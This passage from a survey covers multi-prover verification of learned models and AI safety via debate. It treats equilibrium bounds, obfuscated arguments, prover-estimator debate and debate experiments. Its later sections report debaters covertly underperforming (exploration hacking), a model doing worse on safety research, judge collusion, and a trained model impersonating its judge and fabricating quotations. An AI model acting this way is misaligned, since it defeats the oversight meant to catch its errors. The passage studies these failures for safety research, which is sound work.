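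If a prover's total is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong. An honest opponent points to a wrong part in every round, so the last claim is also false, and the learner detects this. If the prover being checked is honest, all its numbers are right, so the last claim is true wherever the opponent points. The learner checks both provers' totals and keeps one that passes. For a billion inputs, this takes 30 rounds per prover, and the result is never wrong. With only one prover, nobody would tell the learner which part is false, which is why sum-check needs polynomials and random points.

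For example, suppose there are eight inputs, and the models differ on 001, 100 and 110. Model h₁ is right on 001 and 110, and h₀ is right only on 100. A liar who promotes h₀ wants to hide 110, so it claims that S has two members:

| Round | Liar's numbers | True numbers | Honest prover points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 starting with 0, 1 starting with 1 | 1 and 2 | Inputs starting with 1 |
| 2 | 1 starting with 10, 0 starting with 11 | 1 and 1 | Inputs starting with 11 |
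| 3 | 0 for 110, 0 for 111 | 1 and 0 | 110 |

The learner runs both models on 110, finds that they differ, and rejects the liar's total. The honest prover's total of three passes.

Now the learner draws i = 3. The right answer is 110, but the liar sends 100, where its own model is right. The models differ on 100, so the learner uses the certified sum to count the members of S that come before 100. It finds one instead of two, so it rejects this answer too. Over many draws, the learner finds that h₁ is right about two thirds of the time and chooses h₁. It could have checked all three members of S directly, but the same steps work for a set with 2⁵⁰ members among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

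The learner could also apply the certified sum to the difference between the two losses and find the better model exactly, with ε = 0. But the honest prover would then have to know the truth for every input in S, whereas with sampling it needs the truth only for the inputs drawn.

### Unequal probabilities and unequal errors

If some inputs are more likely than others, the learner can't give every member of S the same chance. It can look up the probability of any single input, but S may be far too large to go through. *Certified sampling* solves this with the same two tools:

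1. The parties list S from the most likely input to the least likely.
2. The learner cuts the list into intervals, each longer than the last by a factor of about 1 + δ, and asks for the inputs at their ends.
3. It uses the certified sum to find the total probability of each interval.
4. For each sample, it picks an interval according to these probabilities, picks a random position inside it, and asks for the input at that position.

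The learner treats all inputs in an interval as equally likely. By a theorem of Birgé, this approximation changes the probability of any event by at most δ. For a billion inputs and δ = 1%, about 1,600 intervals are enough. To make up for the inexact sampling, the learner draws more samples, about 21,000 instead of 2,650 for ε = 0.1.

For zero-one loss, the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's loss, with no additive error. Canetti and colleagues first present this result for uniformly distributed inputs, but their proof covers any distribution whose probabilities have a limited number of digits. The communication and the learner's running time are proportional to 1 + 1/ε², multiplied by a power of d and some logarithmic factors. The provers can also run the models and look up the probabilities, so the learner makes at most one query of any kind.

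In many applications, some errors are worse than others. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, h₀ is off by 1 on 90 inputs where h₁ is right, and h₁ is off by 1,000 on one input where h₀ is right. A learner that samples evenly from S would find h₁ right 90 times out of 91 and choose it, although h₁'s loss is 11 times as large as h₀'s. The learner therefore draws each input with a probability proportional to its original probability times the distance between the two models' answers. The input where h₁ is off by 1,000 now makes up about 92% of the draws. For each draw, the learner calculates each model's share of their combined error, and it chooses the model with the smaller average share.

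This works for any *metric* loss, meaning one that behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality. The guaranteed factor is then 3 + ε. Let L be the better model's loss, L′ the worse one's, and μ the average distance between their answers. By the triangle inequality, μ is at least L′ − L, so if L′ is more than (3 + ε)L, then μ is more than (2 + ε)L. The better model's expected share of the error is at most L/μ, which is then below 1/(2 + ε) and so less than one half.

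### What a single prover allows

With one untrusted prover, the learner has to measure some of the true labels itself. It mixes inputs it has already measured into a larger batch, asks the prover to label the whole batch, and rejects if any label contradicts its own measurements. If it rejects, it still doesn't know which model is better. A prover that mislabels 1% of the inputs passes 300 such checks with probability below 5%. For an additive error of η, the learner needs about 1/η measurements and a batch of about 1/η² inputs.

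For a purely multiplicative guarantee, a learner with only one prover would have to measure almost every input, because the two models may differ on just one input and the prover may lie about only that one. With a second, honest prover, the learner needs only one measurement.

Goldwasser and colleagues designed the single-prover setting for the harder problem of checking whether a proposed model is nearly as good as the best one in a whole class. Estimating one model's loss is easy, but a loss of 15% could be excellent or terrible compared with the rest of the class. They found one class for which checking takes far fewer samples than learning, and another for which it takes about as many. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) proves that in a variant of this setting, the number of samples the verifier needs grows with the class's Rademacher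 complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. The two-prover protocols avoid this difficulty partly because they only compare two given models.

### What the learner and the provers must be able to do

A single measurement is enough only if the learner can choose which input to measure. A hospital that has only records of past patients can't choose. Suppose two models differ on one input, which occurs with probability η, and one of the models is always right. A dishonest prover can act exactly as an honest prover would if the other model were the correct one. The learner can't tell the provers apart until that input appears in its records, so it needs about 1/η records, or about a million if η is one in a million.

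The learner must also be able to check how likely a given input is. Suppose it knows the correct output for every input, and h₀ is wrong only on one input and h₁ only on another. One of these two inputs has probability η and the other never occurs. The better model is the one that is wrong on the input that never occurs, but a learner that only sees random inputs again needs about 1/η of them to tell which model that is. For uniformly distributed inputs the probabilities are known, but hardly anyone could state the exact probability of a particular patient or photograph.

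The honest prover may need exponential time if the guarantee allows no additive error. Suppose each model answers yes on one secret input of its own and no on all others, and one of the models is always right. Nobody can tell which model that is until they find one of the two secret inputs, which can take about 10³⁰ queries when inputs are 100 bits long.

Giving the provers the models' full descriptions doesn't remove the problem. Canetti and colleagues show this with 3-SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given formula true. From the formula they build two models. Both check whether the input makes the formula true, but h₀ also requires the first variable to be true and h₁ requires it to be false. They choose one model as the truth by coin toss. If no assignment works, both models always output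 no, and the learner can only guess the coin toss. If one does, the models differ and only one has zero loss, so the learner must find it with probability at least 2/3. Repeatedly simulating the learner and both honest provers would therefore solve 3-SAT. If all three ran in polynomial time, this would be a fast method for every problem in NP.

The provers can be faster if they know something about the models' structure. For example, if each model depends on only j known bits of the input, an honest prover has to try at most 2²ʲ combinations. For j = 10 that is about a million, however long the input is. But a learner without provers would need only about 2ʲ queries, which is about a thousand for j = 10, so the provers save it much less work than in the general case.

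Without such a shortcut, the exponential work makes the purely multiplicative guarantee infeasible for realistic models. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids, too many for any prover to go through to count where two models differ. The version with a small additive error remains feasible, because the learner finds the differences by drawing inputs and the honest prover needs only a few thousand experiments. But this version can't distinguish between two models that differ less often than the additive error allows, and two very accurate models may differ that rarely.

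## From an honest prover to an AI debater trained to win

The protocols so far assume that at least one prover follows its instructions. Someone who trains an AI system can't assume this, because training only rewards results. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who picks the winner. Neither system has to be honest from the start. They hoped that honesty would be the best way to win, so that training would produce it.

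### The debate game

Irving and colleagues had in mind tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. People who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still train one, because they can see which attempts look better. This doesn't work for an answer whose flaws they would never notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be flawed too, and so may any reply to it. In a debate, this exchange continues until the remaining point is simple enough for a person to judge. The rules are:

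1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

Training rewards each agent for winning. The two agents' probabilities of winning add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Alice also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because a debate follows a single line of argument and abandoning it concedes defeat. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE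 this way, as in the 1988 game.

Some questions are too hard to settle in a short debate. An agent may say so, and the judge should reward it if it can defend that claim. Suppose the agents debate who can win a certain game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will take longer, so they play it, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob succeeds, Alice was wrong.

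Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in the debate game. They add that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They hope that, if it is true, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every equilibrium of the game. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against itself, can find such an equilibrium, as it found strong play in Go.

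### Why the verdict is right at equilibrium

The one-honest-prover assumption has two parts. Some strategy must defend the truth against any opponent, and some prover must follow it. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) uses only the first part to define games between competing provers. Whenever the answer is yes, the yes-prover must have a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever the no-prover does, and the same must hold for the no-prover whenever the answer is no. An incentive to win can then replace the assumption that some prover follows the truthful strategy.

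Suppose one agent argues for the right answer and the other against it. Let σ be the first agent's strategy, τ the second agent's, and u(σ, τ) the probability that the first agent wins, which is also the probability that the verdict is right. A protocol with error ε provides a strategy σ\* such that u(σ\*, τ) ≥ 1 − ε for every τ.

At an equilibrium (σ, τ), the agent arguing for the truth can't do better by switching to σ\*. Therefore

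u(σ, τ) ≥ u(σ\*, τ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This agent only has to do at least as well as σ\* would; it doesn't have to play σ\* itself. The argument also holds however the opponent plays.

Real training finds an equilibrium only approximately. If the agent arguing for the truth could raise its probability of winning by at most δ, the same steps give

u(σ, τ) ≥ 1 − ε − δ.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, the verdict is right with probability at least 0.85.

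Training improves the average result over many questions, so in practice δ is an average too. With these numbers, the agent could lose every debate on about one question in ten and still do as well as the bound requires. A kind of question that makes up a thousandth of the training questions adds at most 0.001 to δ, even if the agent always loses on it.

The bound also depends on σ\* existing. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a model in which debaters reveal facts to a judge who can take in only a limited number. Suppose the question is whether ten fair coins show an even number of heads, and the debaters can reveal four coins in total. Whichever four they reveal, the judge still considers both answers equally likely. If the debaters may answer with a probability, and the judge rewards the answer closer to the judge's final belief, both do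 best by answering 50%. The game has an equilibrium, but the judge learns nothing about whether the number of heads is even.

### When both agents choose their answers

The debate rules don't guarantee that either agent defends the right answer. Suppose both give the same false answer and each gets a payoff of 0.5 for the tie. If one agent switches to the right answer and plays σ\*, its payoff rises to at least 1 − ε, or 0.95 in the example. Agreeing on a false answer is therefore not an equilibrium if ε is below 0.5. This also holds if the judge picks a winner between identical answers, because at least one agent then wins with probability at most 0.5 and gains by switching.

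The argument extends to agents that sometimes give false answers. Suppose the question has one right answer, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 give a false one. If agent 1 always gave the right answer and played σ\*, it would get at least 1 − ε when agent 2's answer is false and one half when it is right, for a total of at least

q₂(1 − ε) + (1 − q₂)/2 = 1/2 + q₂(1/2 − ε).

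In the same way, agent 2 could get at least 1/2 + q₁(1/2 − ε). If neither agent can gain more than δ by switching, their actual payoffs are at most δ below these values. The actual payoffs add up to 1, so

(q₁ + q₂)/2 ≤ δ/(1/2 − ε).

At an exact equilibrium, δ is zero and neither agent ever gives a false answer. For ε = 0.05, the average share of false answers is at most 2.2% if δ = 0.01 and at most 22% if δ = 0.10.

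All this requires the agents to have opposing interests. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly. But nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply directly, so the agents could earn the reward by telling consistent lies. If each agent received a reward of 1 for agreeing, two agents with the same false answer would have the highest possible reward, and neither would gain by changing its answer.

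### What the agents may still say

At equilibrium the verdict is probably right, but neither agent has to tell the truth throughout the debate. If the rules assign one agent the wrong answer, it has to defend a falsehood and loses with probability at least 1 − ε whatever it says. Irving and colleagues' rules let both agents argue for the same answer, which they consider an advantage because neither agent has to lie.

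An agent that defends the right answer may lie too. Suppose an entirely honest defence wins 95% of the time, and adding an invented detail raises this to 99%. Training the agent to win would then reward the invention. People who read the debate afterwards can rely on the verdict, but some of what the winner said may be false.

Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge punish an agent whenever the opponent shows that it has misled the judge. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), optimal debaters would never lie under such a rule if lies are easier to refute than the truth. In practice, the opponent may miss some lies. Even if an agent loses whenever the opponent exposes the invented detail, inventing it still raises the agent's chance of winning as long as the opponent exposes it less than about 4% of the time, because 0.99 · 0.96 is slightly more than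 0.95. The rule also makes the wrong answer win when the judge punishes a lie told in defence of the right one.

### What training has to find

Training may not reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and then, because neither lies, lose the ability to expose lies. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. During that period, the agent arguing for the truth is far from its best reply, so δ is large and the bound on wrong verdicts is weak.

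It helps if a single strategy σ\* works against every opponent. The bound holds if there is a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, even if these replies differ. But then the agent has to keep finding new replies as the opponent changes.

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) present in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one agent has a successful reply to every strategy the other might use to defend false claims, but the protocol's weakness is that the reply depends on that strategy. The guarantee therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, cover the same class of problems with a protocol in which each side has an honest strategy that works against every opponent. They expect this to make training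 much more stable. Their protocol also gives a guarantee for each individual question, while the earlier one protects against false claims only on average.

Experiments with trained debaters have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models less likely to exploit an AI judge's errors. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

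Irving and colleagues would let users accept a trained agent's answer without a debate. Nobody then rewards the agent for being right or challenges it when it is wrong, so users rely on it to behave as it did in training.

### An honest strategy that a real system can carry out

An agent can learn to do as well as σ\* only if it can carry out a strategy that good. The 2018 PSPACE result assumes perfect play, which no training will produce if computing it takes exponential time. In that case, the best strategy the agent can carry out may lose to a lie that takes little work to construct.

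Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore require an honest strategy that runs in polynomial time, while the liar may have unlimited computing power. They treat human judgement as a black box, which the agents and the verifier can ask questions but can't look into. Their definition prescribes a strategy for each of two provers, A and B, and sets two conditions:

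- If the answer is yes and A follows its strategy, the verifier says yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- If the answer is no and B follows its strategy, the verifier says yes with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The definition describes two honest provers, but only one has to be honest on any given question. The error ε is the larger of 1 − c and s.

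With cross-examination, the number of judgements a person has to make can stay constant even when a task contains thousands. Suppose A drafts a long contract and writes down every step of the work, including 10,000 places where it predicts what a careful person would decide. The verifier checks only the step that B disputes, so a person makes at most one of the 10,000 judgements. An honest B can find a wrong step by going through the work. For a task with T steps, the honest provers need time proportional to T log T.

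Sum-check can't replace cross-examination here, because it needs polynomials that describe the computation and nobody has a formula for human judgement. Single-prover proofs cover all of PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem becomes false when the computation can consult a black box. A second prover solves the problem by showing the verifier which part of the computation to check.

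People don't always give the same judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for answers that vary at random. At each step, A states the probability of a yes, and the two agents then draw the result together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. That part is random if either number is, so one honest agent is enough to keep the draw fair.

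In one example, A reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes one study and states a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the verifier asks many people, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The number of human judgements the verifier needs depends on how sensitive the final result is to them. Suppose that when no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount v, the probability of the final result changes by less than K·v. The number of judgements then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task. But if K is as large as T, which is possible in a long chain of delicate steps, checking a single disputed step takes more judgements than the whole task contains. Even for K = 1, A's estimate has to be within 1/600 of the share the verifier measures, and with the constants in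 the paper, the verifier asks for about 20 million judgements. Its verdict is right with probability at least 60%, and raising this to 95% takes about 65 runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the proof by computer, with different constants.

The protocol is also demanding for the honest agents, who have to write out an argument so complete that people could have checked all of it, and predict human judgements accurately. In a variant where A also has to find the solution, the time limit doesn't include the search. Since human judgement defines what is right, the protocol can't correct a mistake that most people make.

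### Provers with opposing goals

Canetti and colleagues note that refereed learning protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposing goals. As evidence, they cite a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use, which pays competing provers for telling the truth, and similar behaviour in debates. They also argue that if rewards and penalties are large enough, each prover has reason to offer the best model it can and to avoid inconsistencies its rival could expose.

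The equilibrium argument suggests how large the reward has to be. Suppose winning pays R and playing σ\* costs C. At equilibrium, the prover arguing for the truth earns at least as much as it would by playing σ\*. Its strategy costs at least nothing, so

u(σ, τ) ≥ 1 − ε − C/R.

The effort of honest work therefore has the same effect as imperfect training. If the reward for winning is 100, the effort of honest work is equivalent to a loss of 4, and ε is 0.05, the verdict is right with probability at least 0.91. If the reward is only 10, the bound falls to 0.55.

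Incentives also can't make provers more accurate than the verifier can measure. Canetti and colleagues consider a verifier that can't distinguish models whose losses differ by less than η. Once a company's model has a loss below η, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, and the company has no reason to improve it further. If the verifier can compare two losses by their ratio, the company has a reason to improve even a very accurate model.

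The following table compares AI debate with two of the protocols that assume an honest prover:

| | 1988 game | Kol and Raz | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assumed to be honest | At least one prover | One of the two provers | Nobody, but training has to produce an agent that can defend the truth |
| What honesty costs | Perfect play, which can take exponential time | Time polynomial in the size of the circuit | Perfect play in the 2018 analysis, or slightly more than the time to write out the full argument in doubly-efficient debate |
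| Whether messages are public | They can be | The questions must stay private until both replies arrive | Both agents see the debate, except for the random numbers they draw separately |
| What the verifier can check without error | Whether each move is legal and who has won | Whether values match at the chosen points, including one value of the input's extension | Mechanical steps, but not human judgements |

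## When no AI debater may be honest or able to defend the truth

The equilibrium argument replaces the honest prover with an incentive to win. This works only if some debater could defend the truth and the judge would reward it for doing so. With AI systems, both debaters may hold the same false belief, or the one arguing for the truth may be unable to find the flaw in a lie. Debaters may also deliberately underperform in training, and the judge may get the last step wrong.

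### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Suppose that each of five provers is honest with probability 0.3 on a given question. If each prover's honesty is independent of the others', at least one is honest with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If the provers are always either all honest or all dishonest, the probability stays at 0.3.

Language models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

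Copies of a single model are even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that in groups of AI judges that all use the same model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

The same work uses a simple statistical model that predicted the accuracy of single-model groups to within two percentage points. Applied to the five provers, it gives the probability that the next prover fails after k others have failed:

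(0.7·(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.7, a second prover fails 91% of the time if the first has failed. Multiplying these probabilities for all five provers gives:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that at least one of five is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 32% |
| 1 | 30% |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more hopeful figure from a test of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although a majority vote was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. A protocol needs a prover that can defend the right answer as well as give it, so the 98.4% doesn't show that an honest prover was almost always present and voting failed to find it. On questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, and a model that guessed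 correctly couldn't defend its answer.

If two copies of one model choose their own answers, they will often choose the same false one, and the judge will see no disagreement. One remedy is to reward one copy for opposing the other, whichever answer it would have chosen itself. In the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, one copy solves maths problems, and the other gets more reward the less the judge accepts the solutions. The second copy can still expose only the errors it can find.

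Assigning sides also has a drawback. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both debaters are copies of a model that holds a false belief, the one assigned to defend the truth probably starts at a disadvantage. The experiment didn't test this directly, because its questions were matters of opinion and it couldn't measure how often judges were right.

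### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

A debater can know the right answer and still lose. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Suppose a number N is the product of two very large secret primes, and a liar claims that N is prime. The liar divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime, so both know there is a flaw. Finding it would mean finding a factor, and there is no known fast method for that on ordinary computers. An honest debater who picks a range at random is right one time in ten. The liar then divides that range into ten again, and after three rounds the chance that the honest debater's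 chosen range still contains the factor is only one in a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find. But they had also run debates between people about physics, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The liar looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues from that subclaim to its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar can be relying on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

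A judge who checks single steps can hardly tell a long argument with a few wrong steps from an honest one, because almost every step is right. Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them less than halfway, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a debate is trustworthy only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

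Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having one agent write out the entire argument, which is impractical for the longest tasks.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues from 2025, the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

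1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable a yes is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob states how probable every combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The protocol works out what these numbers imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice predicted, she earns the difference on average. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it.
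5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with it. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's numbers.

In the example with the ten ranges, Bob can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice picks a range at random, says that 90% is too low, and the judge could check that range. Nine times out of ten she is right and earns 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

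0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.

The lie earns Alice nothing, even though Bob doesn't know where the factor is. If Alice knew where it was, she could avoid that range and earn 0.1 every time, so Bob's estimates must be good enough that she can't find errors in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this on average with somewhat more computation than Alice uses.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose N is prime and all ten of Alice's claims are true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The probability he gives each claim of being true is only 0.1 too low, but together his statements imply that Alice's conclusion is certainly false.

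The protocol therefore needs arguments that aren't too sensitive to changes in their parts. An argument is ρ-stable (this ρ is unrelated to the correlation above) if, at each step, changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ·ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. To take away the majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on 100 of those 400, which means giving each a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4.

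The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so a small error by Bob further down outweighs a large one further up. With d levels below the original question, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average if she can answer all the subclaims. If her answers are right only with probability c, Bob can limit her average earnings to about c/ρᵈ⁺¹. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the most she can lose by answering wrongly is about 1/4,096. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρᵈ, which is about 1,000 here and 100,000 for ρ = 10.

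If the only argument Alice can find is less stable than the protocol requires, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of failure. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, because these often depend on every step, and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for q = 10, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find one, because it constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

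### Debaters that hold back

A debater may be able to expose a lie and still not do it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rule this out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The developer has to defend four claims:

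- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent gives few wrong answers.
- The error rate stays low after training, because the company keeps training the agent while it works.
- The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

The first claim fails if a model avoids certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. If two copies of a model both avoid the same strong objection, each may still win half of their debates, and the results look normal. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) shows that a model can do worse work without saying so. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when framed as capabilities research.

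The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to train one debater further against a fixed opponent and see whether it starts winning much more often. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

The debaters could also collude with the judge. People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so an AI model would imitate their judgements, and it might deliberately misrepresent those judgements to help the system it is judging. Buhl and colleagues would use tests to show that the judge model isn't capable of this, but they leave open whether a sufficiently good judge could pass such tests.

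For the last claim, they assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and they restrict what the agent can do. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after perhaps 12 hours, and its final paper has to survive several debates. They don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises alignment safety cases in general because they tend to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

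There is some evidence that rewards can overcome a tendency to mislead. In one part of the experiment with maths problems, the researchers prompted the model to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as without it. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and didn't repeat it with misbehaviour that a model had learned in training.

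### Judges that make mistakes

In the 1988 game, the verifier only has to apply the rules, so it never misjudges the final position. A person or an AI model may misjudge the final point of a debate, and the whole verdict depends on that point. Random errors do limited harm because they average out over many debates. Systematic errors are worse because a liar can look for them. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of possible final points wrong, even when asked again. If a liar can steer the debate to any of 100 randomly chosen points, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

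Most experiments up to 2024 hid information from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, debaters argued about a short story, and the judge could read only the excerpts they quoted. Debate often helped in such experiments, partly because the debaters supplied missing evidence. When the judge could see everything, the gains were small or absent.

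Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its solution unopposed. In three of five pairs of models, the second copy improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

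The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two other pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, in which a second prover is useful because it points to something the verifier can check.

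Human judges have benefited from debate more consistently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate between two AI systems and fell by 1.3 points after consulting only one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates were about little-known technologies, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement in three short turns each. AI models judged the same debates, without any induced belief in the results below:

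| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, did no better than before.

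The last column is also the share of debates that the truthful debater won. With human judges, the percentages correspond to wins with 53 of 92 judges, which is too few to rule out chance. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the truthful debater won 90% of the time, but GPT-5.2 would have chosen the true statement 85% of the time without a debate. With Gemma-3-4B, a small model, the lying debater won slightly more often. So being truthful did not by itself give a debater a reliable advantage in these debates, and the result depended heavily on the judge.

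The equilibrium argument is about debaters trained to win debates, and none of these had been. The experiment with maths problems did include such training, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model solving the problems soon learned to fool the judge. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. This didn't happen with a critic, and accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

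But this worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Nearly two thirds of the model's solutions were right at the start, so the critic was presumably winning many debates in which it was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply undid part of the damage.

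Using several judges can also reduce judge error. In the experiments with people, groups that voted were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. AI judges gain much less because they share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

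Letting AI judges discuss the case can even favour the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The effect reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, where lone judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time.
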